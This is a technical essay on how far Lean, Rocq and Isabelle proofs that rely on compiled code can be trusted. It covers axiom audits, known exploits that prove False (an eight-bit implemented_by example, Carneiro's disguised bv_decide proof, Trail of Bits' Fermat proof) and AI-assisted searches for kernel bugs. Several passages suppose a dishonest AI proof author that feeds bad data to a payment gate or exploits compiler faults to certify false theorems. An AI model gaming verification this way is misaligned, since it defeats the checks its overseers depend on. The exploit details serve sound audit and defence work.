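Native evaluation can be much faster than evaluation in the kernel. In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (2026) ran the same check both ways on a certificate for the number of ways to cover a 4 × 4 board with dominoes. The kernel took 24 seconds and the compiled code took 16 milliseconds, a factor of 1,500. For a 6 × 6 board, the kernel exceeded 64 gigabytes of memory. Native evaluation also works for some procedures on which the kernel gets stuck, such as those whose recursion relies on a separate termination proof. The kernel may have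 to evaluate that proof along with the program, while the compiler discards it.

### From one general axiom to one per computation

Lean has had two designs for letting the answer in. Kyle Miller, a Lean developer, described the older one in a chat thread, Rothgang's *Linter for native_decide* (2025). To prove a statement p, the tactic first defined a Boolean constant, `auxdef`, as the result of the decision procedure for p. It then stated a lemma with this proof:

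```lean
of_decide_eq_true (Lean.ofReduceBool auxdef true rfl)
```

The axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool` states that if `Lean.reduceBool a` equals `b`, then `a` equals `b`. When the kernel reached `Lean.reduceBool auxdef`, a special rule made it run the compiled code for `auxdef` and replace the expression with the result. If the result was `true`, the kernel accepted `rfl` ("both sides are the same") as a proof of `Lean.reduceBool auxdef = true`. The axiom then gave `auxdef = true`, and the proposition `p` followed.

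For such a theorem, `#print axioms` listed `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. The second axiom asserts nothing of substance and labels proofs that rely on compiled code. The two entries were the same whether a proof used one computation or a thousand, and they did not identify the computations. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, complained that a reader could not easily tell whether a well-tested tactic or something else had introduced the axiom.

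Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced a new design in February 2026, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026) lists it among the highlights of the March release. The tactic now runs the compiled code itself, before the kernel is involved. Lean's documentation describes the function that does this. It takes a Boolean expression without free variables, compiles and runs it, checks that the result is `true`, and adds an axiom stating that this particular expression equals `true`. Breitner gave the axiom list of a test theorem under each design:

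```
up to 4.28:  [propext, Classical.choice, Lean.ofReduceBool,
              Lean.trustCompiler, Quot.sound]
since 4.29:  [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound,
              bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5]
```

The new name includes the names of the theorem (`bv_axiomCheck`) and the tactic that ran the code (`bv_decide`), and a reader can click on it in the editor to jump to the tactic call. The axiom's statement is also specific. If the proof of `step_grid` used `decide +native`, the axiom would state that the decision procedure for those 40,401 pairs returns `true`. A sceptic could try to prove that statement with `decide +kernel`.

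The new design also simplifies checking. External checkers could not check these proofs under the old design because they lacked access to Lean's compiler. Now the proof contains an ordinary axiom, so an external checker that permits the axiom can recheck everything else. But it can't confirm the axiom without repeating the calculation by the rules of the logic, and people mostly choose native evaluation because doing the calculation that way would take too long.

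The proof still depends on the same assumption. In Horatiu Cheval's thread *Type theory of lean 4* (2022), Carneiro said that a consistency proof for Lean with `reduceBool` would have to assume that every answer from compiled code agrees with the logic. The new axiom list states that assumption separately for each answer. The same compiler and compiled code still produce the answers, and a wrong answer becomes a false axiom. Audit scripts that search only for the two old names will also miss the new ones.

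### What comes with the compiled code

Fichte and Szeider give an unusually complete list of what their native evaluations require. The list includes Lean's compiler and its runtime, which manages memory and supplies basic operations. The runtime includes GMP, a widely used library for big numbers. Their checker also comes as a precompiled library, which Lean loads without testing whether the machine code matches the definitions given to the kernel. They built both from the same source, but a user who receives the two files separately has to trust that they match.

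The kernel is also a compiled program, but a sceptic can recheck a proof with a kernel that someone else wrote in another language. An error in the C++ compiler that built the official kernel would then probably not matter. No one can recheck a native axiom like this without a second way to run the code. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, drew a similar contrast between GMP and Lean's compiler in Cheval's thread. He wrote that GMP has a simple specification and heavy testing, and that other libraries could replace it, while Lean's compiler was new, did something much more complicated, and had no second implementation.

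The other items on the list are replacements. Lean has three ways for programmers to tell the compiler to use one function in place of another.

The attribute `extern` replaces a Lean function with code from outside Lean, often written in C. Jam (2021) pointed out in *Bypass lean functions with lean functions at runtime?* that Lean's own addition works this way. Its logical definition counts up one step at a time, which suits proofs by induction but would be slow to run. Running programs call a fast external routine instead, and the kernel never compares that routine with the logical definition.

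The attribute `implemented_by` replaces one Lean function with another. According to Lean's documentation, nothing checks that the two are equivalent, and a wrong replacement makes it possible to prove `False` with `native_decide`.

The third attribute, `csimp`, is safer because it requires a proof that the two functions are equal. But that proof may itself rest on axioms, and the audit does not pick them up. Carneiro warned in 2022 that someone could justify a `csimp` replacement with `sorry`, and that the dependence on `sorry` could get lost on the way to the final theorem. According to Lean's documentation, a `csimp` theorem also affects only code compiled after it, so code compiled earlier may still call the old function. To find out which program ran, a reviewer therefore has to know which replacements were in force when each part was compiled.

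None of these replacements appears in the axiom list under either design, because `#print axioms` follows the definitions given to the kernel and the replacements exist only for the compiler. Carneiro concluded in 2025 that anyone who accepted `Lean.ofReduceBool` was trusting the compiler and an unbounded set of extensions to it. The axioms introduced since then identify the computation but not the replacements it used.

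### Addition on eight bits

A small example shows how a replacement can go wrong. Suppose a programmer wants faster addition and supplies a version that keeps only the last eight bits, as a small processor would:

```lean
def add8 (m n : Nat) : Nat := (m + n) % 256

@[implemented_by add8]
def add (m n : Nat) : Nat := m + n

theorem fits : add 200 100 ≤ 200 := by decide +native

theorem wrong : False := absurd fits (by decide)
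```

In the logic, `add 200 100` is 300. The compiled program calls `add8`, which returns the remainder of 300 divided by 256, which is 44. Since 44 is at most 200, the compiled test succeeds and Lean adds an axiom stating that "`add 200 100` ≤ 200" returns `true`. In the last line, plain `decide` evaluates the same test by the rules of the logic and gets `false`. Together, the two results prove `False`. The axiom mentions `add` but not `add8`, and the definition of `add` is correct, so a reader of the axiom would see the false claim but not its cause.

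The mismatch can also do harm without causing a contradiction. Suppose the gate's `step` function uses `add` instead of "+", and someone proves the theorem about all 40,401 pairs by native evaluation. The compiled gate wrongly approves every request for which s + a is 256 or more, which is over a quarter of the pairs (10,585). But the amount it then records is s + a − 256, which is at most 400 − 256 = 144, so the test "at most 200" succeeds for every pair. The theorem is true, because the gate in the logic does stay within the limit. But after the agent has spent $200, the compiled gate will pay out another $100 and record the total as $44. Native evaluation ran the faulty code on every relevant pair and did not reveal the fault, because the theorem compares the limit with the recorded amount and not with what the gate has paid.

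### `bv_decide` and the solver it need not trust

Wrapping around at 256 is correct if the model includes it. Real processors compute this way, so proofs about machine code must account for it. Lean has a type for numbers with a fixed number of bits, and version 4.12 introduced a tactic for them, `bv_decide` (Lean, 2024). AWS's LNSym project, which verifies cryptographic routines written in ARM assembly, uses this tactic.

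Suppose the gate stores its total in eight bits, the model does the same, and the author wants to prove that an approved payment never lowers the recorded amount. The claim is false in general, because 200 + 100 wraps around to 44. It becomes true if the gate also rejects requests above $55, since s + a is then at most 255 and can't wrap around.

To prove the corrected claim, `bv_decide` looks for a counterexample and shows that none exists. It first simplifies the claim with ordinary proof steps, which need no special axiom. If that does not prove the claim, it translates the negated claim into a formula about single bits, a step called bit-blasting. The gate has 16 unknown bits, eight for s and eight for a, and the formula describes how the addition and the comparisons act on them. An external program called a SAT solver then searches for bit values that make the formula true. Without the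 $55 limit, it could return the bits of 200 and 100. The limit rules out all such values, so the solver writes a refutation, a list of logical steps from the formula to a contradiction.

Compiled Lean code repeats the bit-blasting and checks the solver's refutation step by step, so Lean does not rely on the solver's verdict. A theorem in Lean's library guarantees that the original claim holds if this check succeeds, and the native axiom states only that the check returned `true`. If a bug makes the solver write a bad refutation, the check fails and the author gets no theorem. Kim Morrison, another Lean developer, wrote in Breitner's thread that users need not trust the SAT solver at all, but they do trust the code that verifies its output. The algorithm behind that code has a machine-checked proof, so they are trusting the compiled version to do what the definitions describe.

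Carneiro suggested that small refutations could go through the kernel. Henrik Böving replied in the same thread that the obstacle is the repeated bit-blasting, because it relies on hash tables with up to hundreds of thousands of entries. Nearly all the practical problems he had seen produced circuits with hundreds to millions of nodes.

Böving also argued that the trusted code behind `bv_decide` is limited, because only replacements in Lean's core library can affect it, and people can review those. Lean's guide to validating proofs likewise describes specific uses of native evaluation inside honest tactics as generally trustworthy, because the extra code is fixed and vetted. With `decide +native`, the proof author chooses the program, so the trusted base includes every `implemented_by` or `extern` replacement in any library the program uses. This distinction holds only if the tactic is the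 real one, and Carneiro responded with a proof of `False` disguised as the output of `bv_decide`.

### Terabytes of certificates

Fichte and Szeider's tool, count-catcher, uses the same approach on a far larger scale to prove how many solutions a logical formula has. One of its theorems states that there are exactly 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8, which are 8 × 8 grids where each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. An ordinary program does the counting, and another writes certificates for the result. A checker that Fichte and Szeider proved correct in Lean then runs as compiled code to check the certificates. The certificates take up 7.9 terabytes, and Lean needed 90 hours. The tool splits the problem into 737 counts with two native evaluations each, so the theorem's axiom list has 1,474 native entries. Fichte and Szeider describe the trusted base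 as the same as that of `bv_decide`.

Half of these axioms depend on refutations that are too big to put in a Lean file, so the checker reads them from disk in blocks while it runs. In the logic, the function that supplies the blocks is a constant with no definition, and only its compiled implementation exists. The checker's soundness theorem holds for every function of this type, so nobody has to trust the contents of the file. But a kernel could not recompute such an axiom even with unlimited time, because it has no definition of the function to evaluate. Users have to trust that the compiled code delivered each block exactly once.

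Proving the checker correct still removes a great deal of risk. Fichte and Szeider ran an older checker, written in C without a correctness proof, and it reported wrong counts for 7 of 91 certificates. For one graph with 100 vertices, the first 13 digits of its answer were right and the last six were wrong. The cause was a mistake in how it simplified fractions, and changing one line fixed it. A proof of the algorithm would have excluded that kind of error, but it would not exclude an error by Lean's compiler. Testing provides some evidence against such an error. Fichte and Szeider gave their own checker more than 12 million small certificates, many with deliberate mistakes, and compared its verdicts with a direct count. It accepted only certificates with the right count.

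### Rocq and Isabelle

Rocq can run compiled code as part of checking a proof. The tactic `vm_compute` translates an expression into bytecode and runs it on a modified version of the OCaml interpreter, while `native_compute` uses OCaml's compiler to produce machine code. Melquiond's slides show that both tactics mark the proof term, with `<:` for bytecode and `<<:` for machine code, and the kernel uses the mark to choose how to compare two expressions. Rocq's *Module Nativeconv*, part of the kernel library, implements the native comparison by compiling to OCaml. The kernel therefore starts the computation itself, as Lean's did up to version 4.28, but no axiom records it. `Print Assumptions` lists axioms, not these marks, so a theorem that depends on OCaml's compiler can have an empty list.

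Floating-point numbers are a partial exception, because Rocq declares their basic operations as axioms, which appear in the list. Both tactics carry out these operations with the processor's floating-point instructions. The list therefore shows that a proof uses floating-point numbers, but not whether compiled code did the calculation.

Compiled code stays closer to the definitions in Rocq than in Lean. Melquiond describes Rocq's translation to OCaml as mostly straightforward, with special treatment for a few built-in types such as 63-bit integers, floating-point numbers and arrays. In Lean, a library author can add one line that replaces a function's compiled code, and that line becomes part of the trusted base of any native proof that uses the function.

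Isabelle offers both kinds of evaluation. Its `code_simp` method computes with proved equations inside the logic. Its `eval` method generates a program in ML, Isabelle's implementation language, and runs it. Isabelle accepts the answer through an oracle, so `thm_oracles` shows that the proof used generated code. The equations used to generate the program must be theorems, much like the equalities that `csimp` requires. But users can also map Isabelle functions directly to ML code without a proof, as with `extern`, and the oracle's tag does not show these mappings.

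| Method | What runs the computation | What the dependency report shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, `decide +kernel` | The kernel, by the rules of the logic | No extra entry |
| Lean, `decide +native` up to 4.28 | Compiled code called by the kernel | `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler` |
| Lean, `decide +native` since 4.29 | Compiled code called by the tactic | One named axiom for each computation |
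| Rocq, `vm_compute` | Bytecode called by the kernel | No entry for the computation |
| Rocq, `native_compute` | Machine code called by the kernel | No entry for the computation |
| Isabelle, `eval` | Generated ML code | The name of the oracle |

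## Is it reasonable to trust the compiler?

Lean's developers and users disagree about how far to trust a theorem that relies on native evaluation. Carneiro takes the strictest view. Any library can add replacements to the compiler, so in 2025 Carneiro argued that the old marker `Lean.ofReduceBool` was "pretty much useless" for judging trust, except to confirm that it was absent. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, applies that test and bans native evaluation. In Moreira-Rosa's chat thread *About native_decide* (2025), Weiyi Wang defended the ban, though content with native evaluation in personal projects. Wang argued that if Mathlib allowed native evaluation, the idea that this could make Mathlib wrong would spread, whether or not it was true.

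Lean's manual takes a middle position, treating vetted tactics such as `bv_decide` as more trustworthy than general use of native evaluation. Henrik Böving argued similarly in Moreira-Rosa's thread that native evaluation can be fine if one party controls all the code that runs and an attacker controls only the input. For example, the payment company could write a checking program itself and have an AI system supply only the data. A dishonest AI could then send bad data, which the program should reject, but it couldn't choose which functions the program calls.

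Others worry less about trusting the compiler. In GasStationManager's thread *Automated verification of native_decide* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard compared native evaluation with Python. He said that it is easy to cheat with native evaluation, but that people who don't cheat get fast and accurate calculations, as they do from Python without formal verification. Mirek Olšák wrote in the same thread that Lean should eventually trust native evaluation, because the kernel will never be as fast as compiled code.

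### How an author can hide the evidence

Carneiro supported his position with a short file in which `bv_decide` appears to prove `False`. He defined a Boolean constant `lie` as `false` and added a `csimp` rule that lets the compiler replace it with `true`. Such a rule requires a proof that the two are equal, and his proof cites itself. Lean normally rejects circular proofs, but he had marked this one `unsafe`, which permits them. He then defined a second constant, `prog`, as equal to `lie`. Lean compiled `prog` while the rule was in force, so the compiled program returns `true`. The rule was local to one part of the file and no longer applied after it. Native evaluation of `prog` then gave `prog = true`, which contradicts the definition. Finally, he redefined `bv_decide` to insert this proof of a contradiction.

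A reviewer finds `Lean.ofReduceBool` on the axiom list, as with any genuine use of `bv_decide` at the time. The definition of `prog` looks harmless and depends on no axioms, and neither constant has a `csimp` rule any more. The wrong value is visible only in the compiler's intermediate code for `prog`. Carneiro concluded that anyone who accepts such a theorem because "`bv_decide` produced it" is trusting that Lean really ran `bv_decide`. This puts the elaborator and the rest of Lean back into the trusted base, which checking the proof term was supposed to avoid.

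The design Breitner announced in 2026, which gives each computation its own named axiom, partly addresses this problem. In Carneiro's example, the axiom would now state `prog = true`, which one line of ordinary evaluation refutes. But that works only because `prog` is tiny. If an author hid a similar false claim in a calculation too long for the kernel, a reviewer could not refute the axiom by evaluating it and would have to rerun the real tactic in a clean copy of Lean.

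In Voss's thread *Trusting native_decide* (2025), Carneiro called the compiler "unsound by design" and compared it with `sorryAx`, which is also inconsistent on purpose. `sorryAx` does no harm because an axiom audit shows when a proof uses it, and he wanted audits to show the compiler's replacements too. Lean could ban `implemented_by` and `extern` in native proofs or permit only those on an approved list, and it could track the axioms behind `csimp` proofs. Most of this has to happen during compilation, because the stored file contains the compiled result but no record of how it was produced.

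### Fermat's Last Theorem from a string

Carneiro's contradiction relied on a false rule that he had planted himself. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published a contradiction that needed no such rule, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. It used `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level Lean function that extracts part of a string. If that part is one byte long and starts at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire string.

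Trail of Bits applied the function to the words "a truly marvelous proof". Ordinary evaluation proves that the resulting piece is empty, while native evaluation proves that it consists of those words. The empty string therefore equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from this contradiction. Trail of Bits used it to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor put its blue check marks next to the theorem.

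The axiom audit revealed the problem to readers who knew what to look for. Besides the three standard axioms, it listed `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, where `flt` is the theorem's name. A reviewer who permits only the standard axioms would have rejected the proof at once. But a reviewer who accepted native axioms would have seen nothing odd in the name. To find the problem, they would have had to read the axiom's statement and work out what the string function should return.

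About 90 minutes after the report, one of Lean's developers proposed a fix for a related memory-safety problem, and the project adopted it roughly three hours after the report. Removing the difference between the two values took five days. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the fix is in the release candidate for 4.34.0. Trail of Bits emphasised that the kernel was not at fault.

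This case weakens the argument that the code behind vetted tactics is safe because it is fixed and people have reviewed it. The faulty function was part of Lean itself. In 2025 Böving had argued that the replacements in Lean's core were probably correct because they were among the project's best-tested code. Testing evidently missed this fault, perhaps because no ordinary program extracts text at such a position.

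There is no evidence that the fault ever affected a proof by `bv_decide`. According to Böving, the tactic uses strings heavily, but it would trigger the fault only if it requested a piece of a string at an absurd position. An attacker who controls only the input would have to find one that makes a program they can't change do this, whereas with `native_decide` they can write the faulty call themselves.

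This difference is especially important when an AI system writes the proof. A company that runs a compiled payment gate already depends on Lean's compiler, but only on the parts that the gate uses. If the gate never handles text, a fault in string functions cannot make it overspend. A proof author who may use native evaluation freely can exploit a fault anywhere in Lean or in an imported library, and one fault is enough to prove every theorem about the gate. Trail of Bits found the string fault while testing a code-review method with the language model GPT-5.6, so looking for such faults no longer requires a specialist working by hand.

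### A random answer and an empty axiom list

A reader of the Fermat proof could at least see the native axiom. Three years earlier, *soundness bug* (Carneiro, 2023) had presented a proof of `False` by native evaluation for which `#print axioms` listed no axioms.

He defined a Boolean constant `foo` whose program fetches one random byte, a number from 0 to 255, and returns `true` if the number is at least 128. He then stated one theorem that the compiled value of `foo` is `false` and another that it is `true`. The kernel ran the program separately to check each theorem. Each check succeeds with probability 1/2, so both succeed in one attempt out of four on average. Anyone who repeats the attempt a few times gets two accepted theorems that contradict each other.

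In Lean's logic, a constant's value cannot change. Lean represents a program that interacts with the outside world as a function that takes the world's state as input. Carneiro's program passed the same dummy state each time, so according to the logic it had to return the same answer. But when run, the program ignored the dummy state and fetched a new byte.

The audit missed this because Lean had declared `Lean.reduceBool`, the constant that made the kernel run compiled code, as an `opaque` constant rather than an axiom. An `opaque` constant has a value that proofs can't unfold. A proof needed the axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool` only to get from the compiled value of `foo` to `foo` itself. Carneiro's two theorems were both about the compiled value and already contradicted each other, so he didn't need the axiom. `#print axioms` therefore found no axioms, although the kernel had run compiled code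 twice.

Kim Morrison fixed the audit by making `Lean.reduceBool` depend on a new axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, from version 4.2.0-rc2. The axiom first stated `False`, on the reasoning that anyone who trusts the compiler can prove anything. Within hours, Carneiro reported that "the robots" had discovered how effective the axiom was and asked for a true statement instead, and Morrison made the change. Morrison also changed how Lean represents the state of the world, which blocks the original example.

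Carneiro then posted a variant that uses only features working as intended and hides the random byte behind an `implemented_by` replacement. He accepted blame for this contradiction because anyone who uses `Lean.reduceBool` in effect adopts every such replacement as an axiom, and he had chosen a false one. The real defect was the missing entry on the list. He also said that contradictions through compiled code were much more common than genuine soundness bugs.

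The 2023 case is in one way worse than the Fermat proof, because it also defeats the strict policy of rejecting every theorem with a native axiom. A reviewer following that policy would have rejected the Fermat proof but accepted Carneiro's contradiction before the repair, when a theorem could lack the axiom even though the kernel had not done all the checking itself.

Rocq's fast evaluators have had similar trouble. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reports a number of critical bugs in `vm_compute` and `native_compute`. One allowed a proof of `False` using a type with more than 255 constructors (the basic ways to build a value of the type). Rocq's list of assumptions would not have shown that such a proof depended on either evaluator.

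### Are there no such bugs in practice?

*From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (Ramos and Soria, July 2026) analyses tournament data for the Pokémon trading card game in Lean, using native evaluation for its main results. Ramos and Soria warn that one bug could invalidate all of those results at once, but add that no such bugs have been reported in practice. Given the record above, that statement is easy to misread. It refers to errors in Lean's code generator that affect arithmetic with fractions in one kind of loop, and does not claim that native evaluation has never produced a false theorem.

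Both failures are compatible with the narrow claim. Carneiro's example relied on a program whose answer changes, and the Fermat proof relied on one function with two meanings. Neither involves fractions or shows that the code generator mistranslated a correct program. The Fermat proof also appeared after the paper. But readers who want to know whether native evaluation is safe in general need the broader record, which is much less reassuring.

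Trusting the compiler seems reasonable for the paper's own results. Ramos and Soria had no motive to look for a contradiction, and a Python program had already found the equilibrium that Lean was to check. A false result would require both a compiler error that made a wrong equilibrium appear correct and a matching mistake in the Python program. Lean's checks also caught 14 bugs during development, 11 of which were mistakes in copying percentages from the source data.

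### What kernel evaluation costs

Of the project's 2,627 theorems, 145 (5.5 per cent) use `native_decide` directly, including the headline results. One of these concerns a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Each strategy is a mix of 14 deck types, and a 14 × 14 table gives each type's win rate against the others. To verify the equilibrium, Lean computes how well each type does against the opponent's mix and confirms that none does better than the player's own mix. The equilibrium does not include the most popular deck, which makes up 15.5 per cent of the field.

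Ramos and Soria wrote their matrix calculations with `Fin.foldl`, a library function that runs through the numbers from 0 to n − 1 and accumulates a result. The kernel does not evaluate this function efficiently, so plain `decide` either fails or runs out of time, even on a table with only 196 entries. They could rewrite each check as a recursion over lists, which the kernel can unfold step by step. They consider this tractable but expect it to take considerable effort and make checking much slower. The whole project now builds in about 10 minutes. They have not written a kernel version, so they give no time for one.

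The paper's count of 145 theorems comes from a search of the source text. Any theorem that cites one of them also depends on its axioms, so an axiom audit could find more than 145 theorems that depend on compiled code. The paper also claims "no custom axioms", which is true of axioms written by hand, but the main theorems may still depend on more than the three standard axioms.

In *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*, Mian and Siddique (2026) did the extra work needed to check their proof in the kernel rather than trust the compiler. A whole number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, as with 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 and 9 = 3 × 3. The conjecture is that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful, and they proved this for all numbers up to 10^14. Their theorem depends only on the three standard axioms.

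Ordinary reasoning first narrows the search. If n is even, then either n or n + 2 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. That number is divisible by 2 only once, so it is not powerful. So any triple of consecutive powerful numbers must start with an odd n, and n and n + 2 must both be powerful. Every odd powerful number has the form a²b³ with a and b odd, so a program can list them all. Up to 10^14, only seven pairs of odd powerful numbers differ by 2. The first is 25 and 27, and the number between them, 26 = 2 × 13, is not powerful. A similar argument rules out the other six.

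Mian and Siddique could not run this search in the kernel as a single calculation. Checking all numbers up to 10^8 took 12.6 seconds, but the check up to 10^9 used more than 1.7 gigabytes and did not finish, because the kernel keeps the whole expression in memory. They therefore proved that whenever the check of an interval returns `true`, a given list contains every pair in that interval. They divided the range up to 10^14 into 3,204 intervals and had the kernel check each one in a separate process. They also wrote their own functions for tasks such as square roots, because the kernel cannot unfold the kind of recursion that the library version uses, which is much the same obstacle that stopped Ramos and Soria.

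The 3,204 certificates took 107,603 seconds, or about 30 hours of processor time. They would have taken far longer without a shared list of possible values for b. Every interval needs the same list, so it was computed once, verified by the kernel, and reused. On an earlier set of 320 certificates, which covers numbers up to 10^12, the shared list cut the time from 57,652 seconds to 2,422, a factor of 23.8. Checking the published proofs for both bounds takes about 46 hours of processor time in total.

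Computations outside a proof assistant cover much larger ranges. A 2011 search covers all numbers up to 10^22, but it relies on a program that nobody has documented or verified. A reader can recheck the Lean proof without trusting its authors' programs, but this takes 46 hours of processor time, and few readers will do it. The project's automatic tests do not recheck the certificates either, because that would exceed the free allowance, so most people will rely on the published logs.

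The slowdown from using the kernel instead of compiled code varies greatly. In Moreira-Rosa's thread, a user who replaced native evaluation with an automated kernel proof in a project about physical units reported that it was about 10 times slower. In the domino example from count-catcher, the kernel was 1,500 times slower. At those rates, a calculation that takes compiled code one second would take the kernel 10 seconds or 25 minutes, and a safety claim can easily justify either. The Latin squares calculation took compiled code 90 hours, so the kernel would need more than 15 years at the slower rate.

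### Proving the compiler correct

People can try to prove the compiler correct instead of avoiding it or trusting it. *Self-compilation and self-verification* (Kumar, 2016) describes how this worked for CakeML, a programming language that covers much of Standard ML. Kumar and his colleagues wrote a CakeML compiler as a function in the logic of HOL4, an LCF-style proof assistant, and proved it correct there.

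The compiler itself also had to be translated into machine code, and an ordinary compiler could have introduced its own errors. The CakeML team therefore expressed their compiler as a CakeML program and evaluated the compiler on this program inside HOL4's logic. This produced x86-64 machine code and a theorem that the code implements the compiler, without relying on an unverified compiler. Kumar claimed that the result had a smaller trusted base than any earlier verified compiler. That base still included HOL4, the formal description of the processor, and an unverified wrapper that lets a normal operating system load the code.

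Kumar then applied the method to a proof assistant. He formalised the meaning of higher-order logic, proved that the inference rules in the kernel of HOL Light (another LCF-style system) are sound, and showed how to compile a kernel based on them with the verified compiler. A proof assistant built this way could in principle verify its own machine code, though he only sketched this step. Something must still be trusted without being checked, since his soundness proof starts from a specification of set theory and another proof assistant checked it.

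CompCert, a verified compiler for most of the C language, has seen more industrial use. It has a proof, checked by Rocq, that if CompCert compiles a program successfully and the program has no undefined behaviour (actions such as reading past the end of an array, for which the C standard guarantees nothing), the assembly code behaves as the source code does. Monniaux and Boulmé examined what this proof does not cover.

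Part of CompCert's trusted computing base concerns how the compiler itself runs. Rocq translates the verified compiler into OCaml (extraction), and an ordinary OCaml compiler turns the result into machine code. CakeML avoids this step. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extraction bug that made CompCert produce wrong code, but they note that extraction has had little testing because CompCert may be its only major user. CompCert also calls OCaml functions that have no verified definition, such as the one that assigns variables to processor registers.

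Such calls can fail in the same way as Carneiro's random byte. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of an OCaml function that returns the number of times it has been called. In Rocq, comparing two identical calls provably gives `true`, but the compiled program gives `false` because the second call returns a different number. Rocq's kernel never runs this OCaml code, so the mismatch makes the running program wrong without producing a contradiction in the logic. CompCert's developers add no axioms about what such functions return, and they run verified checks on some of the results.

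The rest of the trusted base connects the theorem to real C programs and real processors. The table lists some faults that Monniaux and Boulmé found in the records of CompCert and CompCert-KVX, a version with extra optimisations.

| Trusted part | A known fault |
|---|---|
| Reading C source code | CompCert measured the wrong one of two variables with the same name and reserved 3 bytes instead of 4 |
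| Expanding compound instructions | On four processor families, copying a block of memory could produce wrong code without any warning |
| Printing assembly code | CompCert-KVX printed "and" where the verified compiler had chosen "nand", which gives the opposite result |
| Describing the processor | The model for CompCert-KVX said that certain invalid reads return 0, while the real processor could return something else |

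After these stages, an ordinary assembler and linker turn the printed text into a program. They are also part of the trusted base unless a separate tool checks their output.

Monniaux and Boulmé also found that, for several processors, CompCert's formal description omitted some of the registers that a compound instruction overwrites. This probably never led to wrong code, because CompCert never kept lasting data in those registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that used one of them and proved the optimisation correct, and the compiler would then have produced wrong programs even though all its proofs still passed.

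*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes nuclear plant control software that developers compile with CompCert, the verified C compiler. It cites tests on randomly generated programs in which CompCert had orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. The developers strictly avoid the CompCert extensions that have no correctness proof. By contrast, Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of seL4, prefers to use an ordinary compiler and verify its output. Monniaux and Boulmé quote him explaining that CompCert and the seL4 proofs use different logics and might make different assumptions about C.

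### Prospects for Lean

A verified compiler for Lean would rule out translation errors, but not the kind of mismatch the Fermat proof depended on, in which the compiled program used replacement code for a library function and that code differed from the function's definition. To rule out such mismatches, someone would also have to prove that every replacement agrees with the definition it stands for, and keep those proofs up to date.

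Lean is unlikely to get a verified compiler soon. Niels Voss, who started the thread *Trusting native_decide*, guessed that the work might cost tens of millions of dollars. Carneiro pointed out that Lean does not store the original definition behind the kernel's and the compiler's versions of a function, so the stored files lack information needed to connect the two. He wrote that Lean will not offer the kind of trust in compiled programs that CakeML or CompCert does. In GasStationManager's thread, Böving said that the development team does not want to repair proofs whenever it changes the compiler. He thought it more realistic to add a separate engine for fast computation that people could trust.

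Jason Rute suggested easier steps in Voss's thread. Lean could add a version of native evaluation without the known exploits, so that only a real compiler bug could produce a false theorem. It could add a tactic that handles the common cases by ordinary proof, or a faster kernel with improvements verified in Lean4Lean. Authors could also use native evaluation for a first draft and replace it later.

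GasStationManager has tried that last idea on AI-written proofs. Aristotle, Kimina Prover and Claude Opus 4.5 all produce proofs with `native_decide`, mostly for small calculations, so GasStationManager set up an AI agent to look for a second proof of the same statement without it. In tests on Aristotle's solutions to problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and on a few proofs by Kimina Prover, the agent eventually succeeded every time. Böving cautioned that this will not work for the large calculations that native evaluation exists for, because the kernel would have trouble checking a full record of the steps, just as it does with the calculation itself. Morrison advised having AI provers leave native evaluation off by default.

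## How reliable are the kernels themselves?

A theorem proved without native evaluation does not depend on Lean's compiler, but it still depends on the kernel. A soundness bug in the kernel lets it accept a false statement. Trail of Bits' fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem left a trace in its axiom list, but a proof that exploits a kernel bug may leave no trace there, because a bad proof term need not depend on any axiom.

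For years Lean's soundness record was excellent. According to *Lean4Lean*, Lean's designers wanted a small kernel partly because of periodic reports of contradictions in Rocq, whose kernel has many interacting features. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel while that version was being released. But a clean record depends on how hard people have looked for bugs, and in 2026 language models made searching for them much easier.

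### The searches of 2026

Between 22 July and 14 September 2026, four releases of Lean fixed eight known soundness problems, at least five of which AI models had helped to find. The table shows seven of them. The eighth was in the module system, which controls what one Lean file can use from another. Comparator, mentioned in the last column, is Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. It rechecks an exported proof outside the program that produced it.

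| Release | Finder | What Lean failed to check or prevent | Could ordinary source trigger it? | Did an external checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Leftover variables in the value of an `opaque` constant | No, only a malicious program in the kernel's own process | Checking with comparator was unaffected |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance; Kiran Gopinathan reported it | The types of some arguments in nested inductive types | No | nanoda did not have this bug; Lean4Lean did |
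| 4.33.0, 10 August | Not named | Whether a type could turn out to be a statement | Not stated | Yes, nanoda |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | Not named | Clashes with names that the kernel generates itself | Not stated | Checking with comparator was unaffected |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Comparisons whose answers depended on earlier comparisons | No | Yes, nanoda and lean-inductive-models |
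| 4.34.0, 14 September | Selsam, as above | Terms for which the kernel could not tell whether a type was a statement | No | nanoda accepted the bad proof; Lean4Lean probably does not have the bug |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | Selsam, as above | Overflow of a counter used in memory management | No | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

In every case where Lean's developers described what triggered a bug, the trigger was a deliberately constructed input, not ordinary Lean source. Lean (2026) advised in the notes to release 4.34.0 that its three bugs matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but not to people who only build their own developments.

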